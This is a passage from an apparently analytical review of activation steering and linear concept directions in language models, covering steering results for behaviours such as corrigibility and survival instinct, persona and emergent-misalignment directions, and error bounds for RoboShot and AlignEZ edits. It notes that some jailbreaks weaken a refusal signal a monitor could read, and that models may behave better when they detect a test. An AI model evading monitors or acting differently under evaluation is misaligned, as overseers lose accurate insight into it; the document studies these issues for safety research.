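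The table gives results at layer 13 on 50 test questions per behaviour. The multiple-choice figures are the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the answer showing the behaviour. The open-ended figures are scores out of 10 that GPT-4 gave to free answers from the 7B model. "Minus" and "plus" mean subtracting and adding the vector at strength 1.

| Behaviour | Choice, minus | Choice, unsteered | Choice, plus | Open, minus | Open, unsteered | Open, plus |
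|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Short-sightedness | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
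| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Adding the vector raised the multiple-choice score for every behaviour except sycophancy. When a system prompt already asked for the behaviour, adding the vector raised the score further in five of the seven cases. The corrigibility score, for example, rose from 0.79 to 0.93.

The open-ended results matter more because free answers contain no answer letters, so a vector that only made the model favour a letter should not affect them. The vectors for short-sightedness and corrigibility transferred well to these answers, while the refusal vector had almost no effect at this strength. Subtracting the vector for coordination with other AIs raised the score instead of lowering it. The evidence is therefore good for several of the seven behaviours but weaker for others. The scores are also averages over 50 questions, so they don't show how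 much the effect varies from one input to another.

Vectors from the base model, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. This makes it less likely that chat training created the directions.

Later work moved from single behaviours to character traits. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) computed directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Each direction came from a written description of the trait, which was used to produce contrasting answers with and without it. Steering along a direction could strengthen or weaken the trait, and the model's activations along it tracked changes in behaviour. When further training changed a model's character, the size of the change correlated strongly with how far its activations had moved along the matching direction.

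In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, computed a direction for misaligned answers from one such model. Removing it also greatly reduced misalignment in versions of the same base model trained on different bad examples. This is some of the stronger evidence that a broad trait can have a shared direction, because an intervention transferred between models, not only a probe. But all the versions came from one base model, so similar directions are less surprising than they would be across different base models.

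If a trait is a direction, the effect of steering should also depend on λ in a simple way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model answered yes or no to statements that such a person might make. The researchers varied both the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt, up to 128.

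Their model has the form

log-odds of the persona's answer = starting value + effect of steering + effect of examples

The effect of steering is proportional to λ, and the effect of examples grows as a power of their number, with an exponent below 1. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The additive form also explains why behaviour can change abruptly, since equal increases in λ can change the probability by very different amounts. If the log-odds start at −4 and each unit of λ adds 2, the probability of the persona's answer is 2% without steering, 12% at λ = 1, 50% at λ = 2 and 88% at λ = 3.

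This is more direct evidence for the linear picture than showing that steering has an effect, because it predicts the size of the effect. But it covers only yes-or-no answers, and free conversation could depend on the direction in a more complicated way.

### Harmfulness, refusal and helpfulness

Much of this evidence is about harm. Three of Bigelow and colleagues' five personas are the "dark triad" of harmful traits, the most prominent persona vector is for evil, and the direction for emergent misalignment comes from contrasting bad answers with acceptable ones. Harm is convenient to study because lists of dangerous requests are easy to find and chat models react visibly to them. There is separate evidence for directions of truthfulness and short-sightedness, but confidence that models represent values in general as directions depends heavily on the evidence about harm.

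Harmfulness is also hard to isolate. Researchers have found directions that strongly influence whether chat models refuse a request. Since these models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, the difference between the two groups' mean activations reflects both harmfulness and refusal. To separate them, researchers need harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers.

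Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that harmfulness was clearest at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal at the tokens between the instruction and the answer. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models classify harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing that classification. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) weakened the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. A monitor that measures refusal could therefore miss a request that the model still represents as harmful.

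The evidence for a helpfulness direction is much weaker, because none of the experiments described here isolates one. Helpfulness is not among Panickssery and colleagues' seven behaviours, and Adila and colleagues' method contrasts helpful answers with harmful ones, so the result could be a direction for harmlessness. An answer can be harmless without being helpful. "I have no comment" is harmless and contains no falsehood, but it is useless to the person asking, and Li and colleagues got more of these replies as they increased the strength of their truthful direction. To isolate helpfulness, researchers would need pairs of harmless, truthful answers that differ only in how useful they are.

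### Concepts that a probe can read but steering cannot control

Concept hierarchies are useful for comparing how well probes and interventions transfer, because they provide many clear cases with known answers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* covers four models and five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The method learns a linear map from the activation for a child concept to the activation for its parent, such as from Osaka to Japan. It then inverts the map to obtain a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". The test examples come from branches of the hierarchy not used in training, so the map may be trained on Europe and tested on Asia.

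The method decodes the parent by picking the direction with the largest dot product with the child's activation. It intervenes by subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's, for example replacing "part of France" with "part of Germany" in the activation for Paris. The intervention succeeds if Germany then becomes more probable than France. In Llama 3.1 8B, decoding accuracy ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations, while interventions succeeded in 35% to 67% of cases. The gap between decoding and intervention was larger in Qwen3 14B. On a set of examples shared by all four models, its decoding accuracy for organisms was 80%, but interventions succeeded only 12% of the time.

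When the map came from one domain and the test from another, decoding often remained fairly accurate but interventions mostly failed, so an edit may not transfer even when a probe does. Decoding and interventions both worked best when the map used 150 to 250 dimensions, out of a few thousand. This means that the whole family of parents occupies a space of about that size, though each parent, such as "part of Japan", still has one direction. These spaces differed between domains.

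Directions for evaluation awareness show another kind of mismatch. A model has evaluation awareness if it distinguishes a test from ordinary use. This matters because a model might behave better when it detects a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed the directions as the difference of means over 16 contrastive pairs. Each pair addressed the same task once to "a real user" and once to "an AI evaluator".

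They then used the direction to separate real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen benchmark question gets a more test-like reading than a randomly chosen user message. Chance is 0.5, and every model exceeded 0.7 at its best layer. The direction did transfer from 16 artificial pairs to natural prompts, but the best-layer results overstate how well the method works, because some other layers fell below chance. User messages and benchmark questions also differ in topic, style and length. The matched pairs make it less likely that the direction depends on these differences, but they don't rule it out.

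Steering towards "evaluation" made models mention more often that they might be in a test. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 3, and the average score rose by up to 1.5 in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. In Qwen3 32B the effect was irregular and many answers were empty. So the direction passes a decoding test in all six models and an intervention test in three of the four where Heidari and colleagues ran one.

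But without steering, the reading for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer. The rank correlation between the reading and the judge's score was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four models it was no higher than for random directions. This is partly because the models rarely mentioned a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored zero. If 5% of answers scored above zero, even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of only about 0.38, but the correlations in the models that mentioned tests most often were still well below that. A monitor would need a stronger correlation because it has to distinguish one prompt from another.

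### Uniqueness and accuracy of the coefficient

A successful intervention doesn't show that the direction is the only one, or even the best one. Suppose that the log-odds of some behaviour equal w · h plus a constant, where w is a vector that summarises everything the later layers do. Adding λθ then changes the log-odds by λ(w · θ), so any θ with a positive dot product with w will produce the behaviour if λ is large enough. For example, a unit vector at 60 degrees to w needs twice the λ of a unit vector aligned with w to have the same effect on this behaviour. The larger λ also causes a larger shift in everything else that θ contains. This would explain why Marks and Tegmark could steer truth with a direction for probable text.

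After Li and colleagues found the best direction for truthfulness in an attention head, they trained a second probe that had to be perpendicular to the first. It still did better than chance, and they concluded that truthfulness occupies a subspace with more than one dimension. The result doesn't prove this, because a second direction could also appear if the data contain a correlate of truth, or if the direction that best decodes truthfulness (the filter) differs from the direction in which truthfulness shifts the activations (the pattern). But it does show that accurate decoding along one direction doesn't rule out other directions that also predict truthfulness.

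Steering needs only approximate linearity, as Ostermann and colleagues also argue. The experiments above support approximate linearity for a fair number of concepts, but not all. They do not show that each concept has one true z that every estimate approximates with some noise.

Classification accuracies are even weaker evidence about the accuracy of the coefficient α, because a classifier only has to put an activation on the correct side of a threshold. Li and colleagues' best probe had an accuracy of 83.3%. If we put its readings on Braun's scale, the average false answer reads −1 and the average true answer reads +1. If the readings in each class are also normally distributed with the same spread, this accuracy implies a standard deviation of about 1.03, and about a third of true answers would have readings below 0 or above 2. We can't tell from the accuracy whether this spread is error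 or whether some answers really contain more truthfulness than others.

Bigelow and colleagues' correlation of 0.98 concerns λ, which the experimenter sets, so it doesn't show how accurately α can be estimated. For truthfulness or harmfulness, researchers have labels for whole texts but no independent measure of α to check an estimate against.

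## The case that errors in the estimated direction limit editing

Suppose harmfulness has one true direction z, and researchers have an imperfect estimate of it, θ. This estimate consists mostly of harmfulness, plus small amounts of many other concepts. On this view, the linear picture is right, and edits fall short because of the error in θ. We can then calculate how much of a harmful coefficient remains after removal for an error of a given size.

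Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison have proved theorems about how errors in the estimated direction affect two editing methods: RoboShot, which edits the vectors of models that match images to text, and the later AlignEZ, which edits a language model's activations. The theorems imply that an error too small to notice in any single concept can ruin an edit when there are thousands of concepts. The theorems also understate the problem, because they describe an average over many possible estimates, while anyone who edits a model has only one.

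### A landbird over water

RoboShot is meant to correct mistakes caused by misleading correlations. Models such as CLIP turn images and written labels into vectors in a shared space and choose the label whose vector has the largest dot product with the image's vector. In Waterbirds, a standard set of test images, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. These models often associate waterbirds with water backgrounds, so they misclassify landbirds photographed over water.

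Adila and colleagues ask a language model for the spurious differences between the two classes and get phrases such as "water background" and "land background". They estimate the harmful direction by subtracting one phrase's vector from the other's and scaling the result to length 1. They estimate a helpful direction the same way, after asking for the birds' true characteristics and getting phrases such as "short beak" and "long beak". RoboShot, which needs no labelled images or training, then removes the image vector's component along each harmful direction and doubles its component along each helpful one.

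The worked example treats water and land as opposite ends of one direction, and landbird and waterbird as opposite ends of another. The image has coefficients of 0.7 for water and 0.3 for landbird. The labels also mix bird and background. The label "waterbird" has coefficients of 0.4 for water and −0.6 for landbird, and "landbird" has −0.4 and 0.6. The image's dot product with "waterbird" is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1, and with "landbird" it is −0.1, so the model wrongly chooses "waterbird".

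The estimated harmful direction is slightly off, with 0.9 of water and 0.1 of landbird. Its dot product with the image is 0.66 and its dot product with itself is 0.82, so removal subtracts 0.66 / 0.82 ≈ 0.805 times this direction:

water: 0.7 − 0.805 × 0.9 = −0.024

landbird: 0.3 − 0.805 × 0.1 = 0.220

The removal step almost eliminates the background component. The dot products are now −0.14 with "waterbird" and 0.14 with "landbird", so the classification is correct. The next step boosts the embedding along a helpful direction that is equally imperfect, with 0.1 of water and 0.9 of landbird. This changes the coefficients to −0.0006 for water and 0.434 for landbird, and widens the margin. But the removal step also took away 27% of the landbird component, even though the estimated direction gave landbird only a ninth of the weight it gave water.

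With one version of CLIP, accuracy on the worst-classified group of Waterbirds images rose from 27.9% to 54.4%, and overall accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Adila and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy improved by an average of 15.98% across nine image and text datasets. The method failed on Waterbirds with ALIGN, another image-text model. Overall accuracy fell from 72.0% to 50.9%, and worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 41.0%. Adila and colleagues found that ALIGN's vectors for the harmful and helpful phrases were hard to tell apart. If so, removing the harmful direction also removes much of the helpful one.

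### The noise model and its theorems

Adila and colleagues analyse such errors by assuming k perpendicular concepts, of which S are harmful, R are helpful and B are benign. Each estimated direction has a fixed coefficient γ on its target concept and random coefficients on all the others, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) introduced AlignEZ in *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*, which they later revised and renamed *Alignment, Simplified*. The revised version uses nearly the same noise model, but with one standard deviation, σ_align, for harmful and helpful concepts and another, σ_benign, for benign ones.

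Let N be the total noise, meaning the expected squared length of everything in θ except its target part. In RoboShot this is (k − 1)σ². In AlignEZ it is

N = (S + R − 1)σ_align² + Bσ_benign²

RoboShot's first theorem gives an upper limit on the average coefficient of a harmful concept s after the whole edit. The average runs over the random noise in the estimates, and the sum covers all the other estimated directions, harmful and helpful:

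|average new α_s| ≤ |α_s| × (N / γ_s² + Σ σ² / γ_t²)

AlignEZ's first theorem concerns removal alone, so its sum covers only the other harmful directions. Its main term is also tighter:

|average new α_s| ≤ |α_s| × (N / (γ_s² + N) + Σ σ_align² / γ_t²)

RoboShot's appendix contains this tighter main term as well, as a corollary.

For a single direction, the main term follows from the removal formula, which subtracts θ multiplied by (h · θ) / (θ · θ). The target concept contributes αγ to h · θ, and θ · θ is about γ² + N. Since the target's coefficient in θ is γ, removal subtracts αγ² / (γ² + N) from its coefficient α in h, which leaves αN / (γ² + N). Every other concept in h also contributes to h · θ, but its noise coefficient in θ is as likely to be negative as positive, so these contributions cancel on average.

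The sum in each bound comes from the small amount of concept s that the other estimated directions contain. For removal, including the sum is conservative, because removing those directions usually takes away slightly more of the harmful coefficient. The sum disappears when there is only one direction, so the calculations below use one.

The second theorem in each paper concerns boosting a helpful concept r:

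average new α_r ≥ α_r × (1 + γ_r² / (γ_r² + N))

A perfect estimate doubles the coefficient, and a very noisy one leaves it almost unchanged. Both versions require α_r to be positive, because boosting an activation that points away from helpfulness moves it further away.

RoboShot's version also assumes that every harmful coefficient in the input is zero or negative, which would exclude the landbird photograph, whose water coefficient is 0.7. Adila and colleagues add the assumption to keep the result simple, and they use it to drop a term that describes how the removal step affects the helpful coefficient. The proof appears to have the wrong index in that term, which contains the harmful coefficient α_s where it should contain the helpful coefficient α_r. With the index corrected, removing each noisy harmful direction reduces the helpful coefficient by a fraction of about σ² / (γ² + N) on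 average, whatever the signs of the harmful coefficients. The assumption therefore doesn't justify dropping the term, but with 4,096 concepts, γ = 1 and σ = 0.01, the term is only about 0.007% of the helpful coefficient per direction.

AlignEZ's version covers boosting without removal, so it doesn't need the assumption. It also appears to contain an error, because the main text multiplies σ_align² by S + B − 1, while the appendix proof uses S + R − 1. The proof matches the model's definitions, since σ_align applies to harmful and helpful concepts, and benign concepts have their own term.

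### Small errors in thousands of concepts

Llama 2 7B's activations have room for at most 4,096 perpendicular concepts. If an estimated harmful direction has γ = 1 on its target and noise of only 0.01 on each of the other 4,095, the total noise N is 4,095 × 0.01² ≈ 0.41, and removal leaves 0.41 / 1.41, or about 29%, of the harmful coefficient on average. If the noise is 0.05 per concept, N is about 10.2 and removal leaves about 91%. The main term in RoboShot's looser theorem gives upper limits of 41% and 1,024% for these two cases. The second limit is uninformative, because 100% would remain without any editing.

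When the noise is 0.05 per concept, θ has almost no overlap with any one unrelated concept, but the small errors together put the estimate 73 degrees from the true direction. To remove at least 90% of the coefficient on average, the noise must be below about 0.0052 per concept.

Adila and colleagues tested the theorems on synthetic data and found that RoboShot worked well with noise up to 10–20% of the signal, but they used only three concepts (one helpful, one harmful and one benign). At 20% noise, the main term implies that about 4% of the harmful coefficient remains. With the same noise per concept and 4,096 concepts, more than 99% would remain. RoboShot therefore tolerates less noise per concept with many concepts than with few.

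If γ is the component of θ along z, and N is the squared length of the rest of θ, then N / (γ² + N) is almost exactly sin²φ. When there are thousands of independent errors, their total squared length hardly varies from one draw to the next, so the angle is nearly the same for every estimate. The direction in which the estimate is tilted does vary, and this matters a great deal for an individual input.

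### What removal does to one activation

To see the effect on one input, let θ have length 1 and write it as

θ = cos φ z + sin φ n

where n is a vector of length 1, perpendicular to z, that points in the direction of the error. Let α be the activation's true coefficient on z and e its component along n. The rest of the activation is perpendicular to both and doesn't affect the result. The reading along the estimate is

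h · θ = α cos φ + e sin φ

Removal subtracts this reading times θ. Because θ has cos φ of z, the new coefficient is

α − (α cos φ + e sin φ) cos φ = α sin²φ − e sin φ cos φ

The first term is the one in the theorems. The second disappears only in an average over errors in opposite directions.

The second term is larger than the first even in the bird example. With an estimate 6.3 degrees off, the first term leaves 0.0085 of water, but the edit actually left −0.024. If the error had had the opposite sign, the estimate would have been 0.9 of water and −0.1 of landbird, and the edit would have left 0.041 of water. The two results average 0.0085, as in the theorem. The landbird coefficient is 0.220 after the actual edit and would be 0.373 after the other. Their average, 0.296, is only 1.2% below the original value, although the actual edit reduced the coefficient by 27%.

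Now take an estimate that is 20 degrees off, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the true direction. On average it removes 88% of a harmful coefficient. Suppose that one activation has α = 5 and e = −10. The new coefficient is

5 × 0.117 + 10 × 0.321 ≈ 3.8

so 76% of the harmfulness remains. The reading h · θ was only 1.3, because the negative component along the error hid most of the harmfulness, and removal can only subtract what the estimate reads. After the edit the reading along θ is exactly zero. A monitor that used the same θ would therefore show no harmfulness, and researchers would need a different estimate, or a test of the model's behaviour, to detect the failure.

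With e = +10, the same edit would overshoot and leave a coefficient of −2.6. With e = −20, the reading would be negative, and removal would raise the harmful coefficient from 5 to 7.0. The coefficient on a particular input can therefore be large even when the average over possible estimates is small.

The typical size of e depends on the source of the error. If the error is equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to z, e is typically about as large as the activation's other coefficients. The remaining coefficient then varies around α sin²φ by roughly sin φ cos φ times that size. At small angles this variation is much larger than the average, because sin φ shrinks more slowly than sin²φ.

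Systematic errors can be worse. If θ contains some of the constant offset that Jorgensen and colleagues described, e can be large and have the same sign for every input. If θ contains text length, e changes with that length, and removal might work on long harmful requests but fail on short ones. The theorems exclude both cases by assuming that the errors are independent and have mean zero. Averaging over inputs wouldn't restore the theorem's figure, because the same error n applies to every input.

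### Adding a fixed amount

Steering does not involve the reading step. Adding λθ to an activation changes its coefficient on z by λ cos φ, whatever else the activation contains. With the estimate that is 20 degrees off, the change along z is 94% of its intended size, and a researcher can correct this on every input by raising λ by about 6%.

The cosine affects removal twice, when the component is measured along θ and when it is subtracted, but affects a fixed push only once. The table compares the two edits for 4,096 concepts and γ = 1. The typical variation assumes that the activation's other coefficients are about as large as α. The looser bound is the main term in RoboShot's theorem.

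| Noise per concept | Angle φ | Share of α left by removal, average | Typical variation in that share | Looser bound on the share | Share of λ that a fixed push keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 7° | 2% | ±13 points | 2% | 99% |
| 0.005 | 18° | 9% | ±29 points | 10% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 33° | 29% | ±45 points | 41% | 84% |
| 0.02 | 52° | 62% | ±49 points | 164% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 73° | 91% | ±28 points | 1,024% | 30% |

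At 0.005 per concept, the estimate has a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction, which most researchers would consider good. Removing the concept with this estimate could still easily leave 38% of its coefficient on one input and −20% on another. Adding a fixed amount along the estimated direction, however, changes the coefficient by 95% of the intended amount on both inputs.

The fixed push also moves the activation by λ sin φ along the error, which is about a third of λ when φ is 20 degrees, and raising λ increases this side effect. Because the push has a fixed size, it can't set a coefficient to zero across inputs. Removal adjusts to each input, but only as accurately as θ measures the coefficient.

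RoboShot's boosting step has the same weakness as removal. It adds θ multiplied by the reading, so the new coefficient is α(1 + cos²φ) + e sin φ cos φ. For a helpful concept with α = 5, e = −10 and φ = 20 degrees, boosting gives a coefficient of 6.2, while a perfect estimate of the direction would give 10.

### AlignEZ's results

AlignEZ is a demanding test for this view of editing, because its estimates come from data that are noisy by design. For each test question, the method prompts a model to describe a good assistant's answer, and then the answer of a "malicious" or "dull and boring" assistant. The model then writes answers to fit each description. The method uses base models, so many of the answers don't fit. Some of the descriptions are also wrong. In the revised paper, Adila and colleagues' list of typical descriptions includes "Demonstrate a commitment to protecting animals from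 harm" among the harmful ones for dangerous requests.

The method discards pairs whose activations are too similar and applies singular value decomposition to the differences within the remaining pairs. Taking differences cancels the offset that all activations share. In the first version, the helpful direction probably pointed largely along that offset, because it was the top singular direction of the helpful activations.

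The edit has changed too. The first version removed a harmful direction and boosted a helpful one, as in the theorems. In Adila and colleagues' summary of the revised method, the edit for each direction θ is

h → h + tanh(h · θ) θ

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is near 0 and levels off at −1 and 1. For small components, the edit is therefore nearly the boosting step in the second theorem. It never moves the activation by more than 1 along a direction, even when the component is large, which limits the damage from a bad estimate. But the edit differs from the removal step in the first theorem, so good results with it don't confirm that theorem.

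The published formula also gives the same edit when θ is replaced with −θ, so the edit doesn't depend on which end of θ is the helpful one. It pushes each activation further towards the end it already leans to. The sign of θ matters only in an earlier step, which keeps directions whose cosine with the question's activation is zero or negative. If such a direction points towards helpfulness, and the activations during the answer lean the same way as the question's, the edit would push them away from helpfulness. The answer's activations may not lean the same way, so it is hard to say what the edit does in practice.

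The revised paper tests four open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of task: mathematics and coding, reasoning, writing, and requests that call for a safe response. GPT-4 compared the edited model's answers with the unedited model's. The net win is the percentage of comparisons that the edited model won minus the percentage it lost. Adila and colleagues report a positive net win in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task (87.5%), with an average of 7.2 points. If each combination had an even and independent chance of a gain, 14 or more gains would occur about 0.2% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the combinations aren't fully independent because they share models and tasks.

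They compare AlignEZ with two methods whose vectors came from a dataset of human preferences. Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention improved 75% of the cases, and Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive activation addition improved 56.3%. The ranking changes when the methods are compared by mean net win. Calculated from the paper's main results, the mean is about 7.4 points for contrastive activation addition, 7.2 for AlignEZ and 3.6 for inference-time intervention. AlignEZ was more consistent than contrastive activation addition, with a standard deviation across cases of about 6 points rather than 18.

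We would expect that difference in consistency if an error in a fixed vector helps on some tasks and hurts on others. But the difference could also come from the data, because AlignEZ builds its directions from the questions in each task, while the other two methods used general preference data, even for mathematics. A fair comparison of the edits would give all three methods the same pairs.

The gains are also modest compared with those from ordinary training. In the first version of the paper, Adila and colleagues compared AlignEZ with the chat versions of the same models. On six sets of questions, Llama 2's chat version had net wins of 11 to 34 points over the base model, while AlignEZ's net wins ranged from −0.7 to 6 points. AlignEZ also improved models already trained on some human preference data, but the net win fell from 3.0 points for a model trained on 1% of the data to 0.9 points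 for one trained on 25%.

An edit can count as a net win even if the edited answer is wrong. One of the paper's examples of an improvement is a riddle about David, who has three sisters with one brother each. The unedited model answered that David has three brothers, and the edited model answered that there isn't enough information to tell. The correct answer is zero, because David is the sisters' one brother.

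### The quality of the self-generated pairs

Adila and colleagues checked the pairs by scoring both answers in each pair with a reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences. In the main text, the intended helpful answer scored higher in 56% to 72% of pairs. The full results in the appendix range from 46.4%, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dangerous requests, to 73.6%, for Mistral Nemo on the same task. The average over all 16 cases is 61%, compared with 50% for chance.

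Such pairs would be a serious problem for a difference of means. Suppose that 61% of pairs are in the right order and the rest are exact reversals. The reversals cancel part of the signal, so the coefficient on the target shrinks to 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.22 of its proper size, while the noise stays the same. If correctly ordered pairs would give N = 0.1 and γ = 1, removing the estimated direction would leave 9% of the harmful coefficient on average. With γ = 0.22, it would leave about two thirds, and getting back to 9% would take roughly twenty times as many pairs.

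Singular value decomposition isn't affected by exact reversals, because reversing the sign of a difference doesn't change its square. This helps AlignEZ when the order within pairs is unreliable. But it doesn't help when the pairs differ mainly in something other than the intended concept. Two poor answers from a base model, for example, may well differ in length or fluency but hardly at all in helpfulness.

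### Nobody has measured the noise terms

Neither paper estimates σ or N for a real model. In RoboShot's synthetic experiment, Adila and colleagues chose the noise themselves. The reward-model scores for AlignEZ measure the quality of the answers, not the error in the direction.

The closest thing to a test on real vectors is an experiment in RoboShot's appendix that tries to reduce the noise. Adila and colleagues asked a language model for many phrases related to a concept such as "land" and averaged their vectors, expecting the unrelated parts to cancel. For four colours and one shape, the averaged vector was slightly closer than the original to photographs of the concept. The cosine for blue rose from 0.213 to 0.229. When they removed the land–water direction from Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy rose from 29.6% without an edit to 31.5% with the original direction and 55.1% with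 the averaged one.

The noise model predicts this result, and the effect is large. But overall accuracy fell from 87.1% with the original direction to 78.8% with the averaged one. A better estimate removes more of the background, which helps when the background is misleading but discards useful information when it isn't. The averaged vector may also represent a broader concept of land that includes more of the things that appear in photographs of it. The experiment can't distinguish this from a reduction in random noise.

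RoboShot's results with different language models also only partly fit the theory. ChatGPT gave the best descriptions, and those from Flan-T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA mostly gave smaller gains. Adila and colleagues suggest that even the weaker models' descriptions were precise enough for the theorems to apply, but across four image datasets, descriptions from the three weaker models raised worst-group accuracy above the unedited baseline in only 6 of 12 cases. On PACS, which mixes photographs with drawings and cartoons, all three models' descriptions lowered it.

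Adila and colleagues tried to predict where AlignEZ would work. They trained a classifier to tell the self-generated helpful answers from the harmful ones, using vectors from a separate text model, and compared its accuracy with the net win. Higher accuracy generally went with a higher net win, most clearly for Mistral, with exceptions for Llama 2 and Llama 3. This suggests that cleaner pairs give better edits. It doesn't show whether the typical error in the estimated direction is 10 degrees or 70, and the theorems have very different consequences in the two cases.

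Said and colleagues' comparison of directions from separate groups of topics allows a rough estimate of how much of a coefficient remains after removing an estimated direction. If two estimates lie at the same angle φ to their long-run average and have unrelated errors, their cosine similarity is about cos²φ. Removing one of them leaves, on average, a share sin²φ of the coefficient along the long-run average direction, which is about 1 minus the cosine similarity. On their figures, that share would be 13% to 26% for English and 60% to 90% for Yoruba.

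These figures come from a few topics per group, and larger samples would lower them. They also omit any error that stays the same across samples. For example, AfroLlama's Yoruba direction mostly measured text length, so removing it might leave the sentiment in place, yet the same estimate would put the remainder at just 6%.

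## The case that a concept has no single direction to estimate

The calculations of what an edit leaves behind all assume a true direction z, which θ approaches as the data improve. Some researchers doubt that assumption. A concept might occupy several dimensions, lie along a curve, or have a direction that depends on the conversation. Many directions might also fit the model's behaviour equally well, so that no test of outputs could single one out. In any of these cases, more contrastive pairs would make θ more stable without making it correct.

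### Circles and curves

The days of the week are the standard example of a concept with no single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one dimension. They took the directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned, grouped those with high cosine similarity, and examined the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use such circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

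Two unrelated concepts can also form a pattern when plotted together, so Engels and colleagues define when a feature needs several dimensions. It does if no rotation or shift of the axes can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that are never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude would fail the first condition, and dog breeds would fail the second. A circle meets both because a point's position on one axis narrows down its position on the other.

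Steering by one fixed vector fails when a concept's values lie on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding that vector to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, so Friday moves back a day instead of forward. Averaging over all the days is worse, because the seven steps lead back to the start and sum to zero. The difference of means for "one day later" therefore converges to δ = 0.

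A graded concept could also follow an open curve. If it follows a quarter of a circle, the direction of increase turns by 90 degrees from the low end to the high end, and the difference of means between the two ends is 45 degrees away from the direction of increase at each end. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) lists curved shapes that other researchers have reported, including helices for numbers and an arrangement of colours that matches human perception.

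Defenders of the linear picture can reply that a circle lies in a plane, which is as linear as a line. Engels and colleagues agree, and call their features linear in that sense. They suggest writing an activation as a sum of small groups of directions, where each group has its own short list of coefficients and is nearly perpendicular to the others. Researchers can estimate a plane from data much as they estimate a direction. But the amount of the concept is then no longer a single number, so a monitor or an edit designed for one number will go wrong.

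The circle of days may also be less continuous than it looks. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around it in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had reported that times of day fill these gaps, so that late on Monday lies towards Tuesday, but Gupta and colleagues found only a slight effect. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the days.

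Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the model uses positions between days. After "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation for "Wednesday" along the circle hardly changed the model's predicted hour. Moving it the same distance off the circle, from early towards late, changed the prediction by one or two hours. So the time of day has something close to its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the days, and each day seems to have its own direction from the centre of the circle. This fits the linear picture better than a continuous ring would. The steps were less marked when they steered at layer 28. The pattern also weakened, but did not disappear, when they excluded the weekday words from the output, so part of it comes from those words themselves.

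There is no obvious reason for a model to represent harmfulness or honesty as a circle, because neither returns to its starting point as it increases. It is harder to rule out that the model represents them along an open curve. For the five personas that Bigelow and colleagues studied, the log-odds of the persona's answer rose in proportion to λ. This is evidence against strong curvature over that range of λ, at least for yes-or-no answers.

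### Several directions for refusal

A behaviour could also depend on several directions, any of which is enough to change it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for sets of perpendicular vectors whose combinations with non-negative weights all control refusal. These combinations form a cone. The researchers drew 256 vectors from each cone, removed each one from the model's activations, and measured how often the model then complied with harmful requests. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

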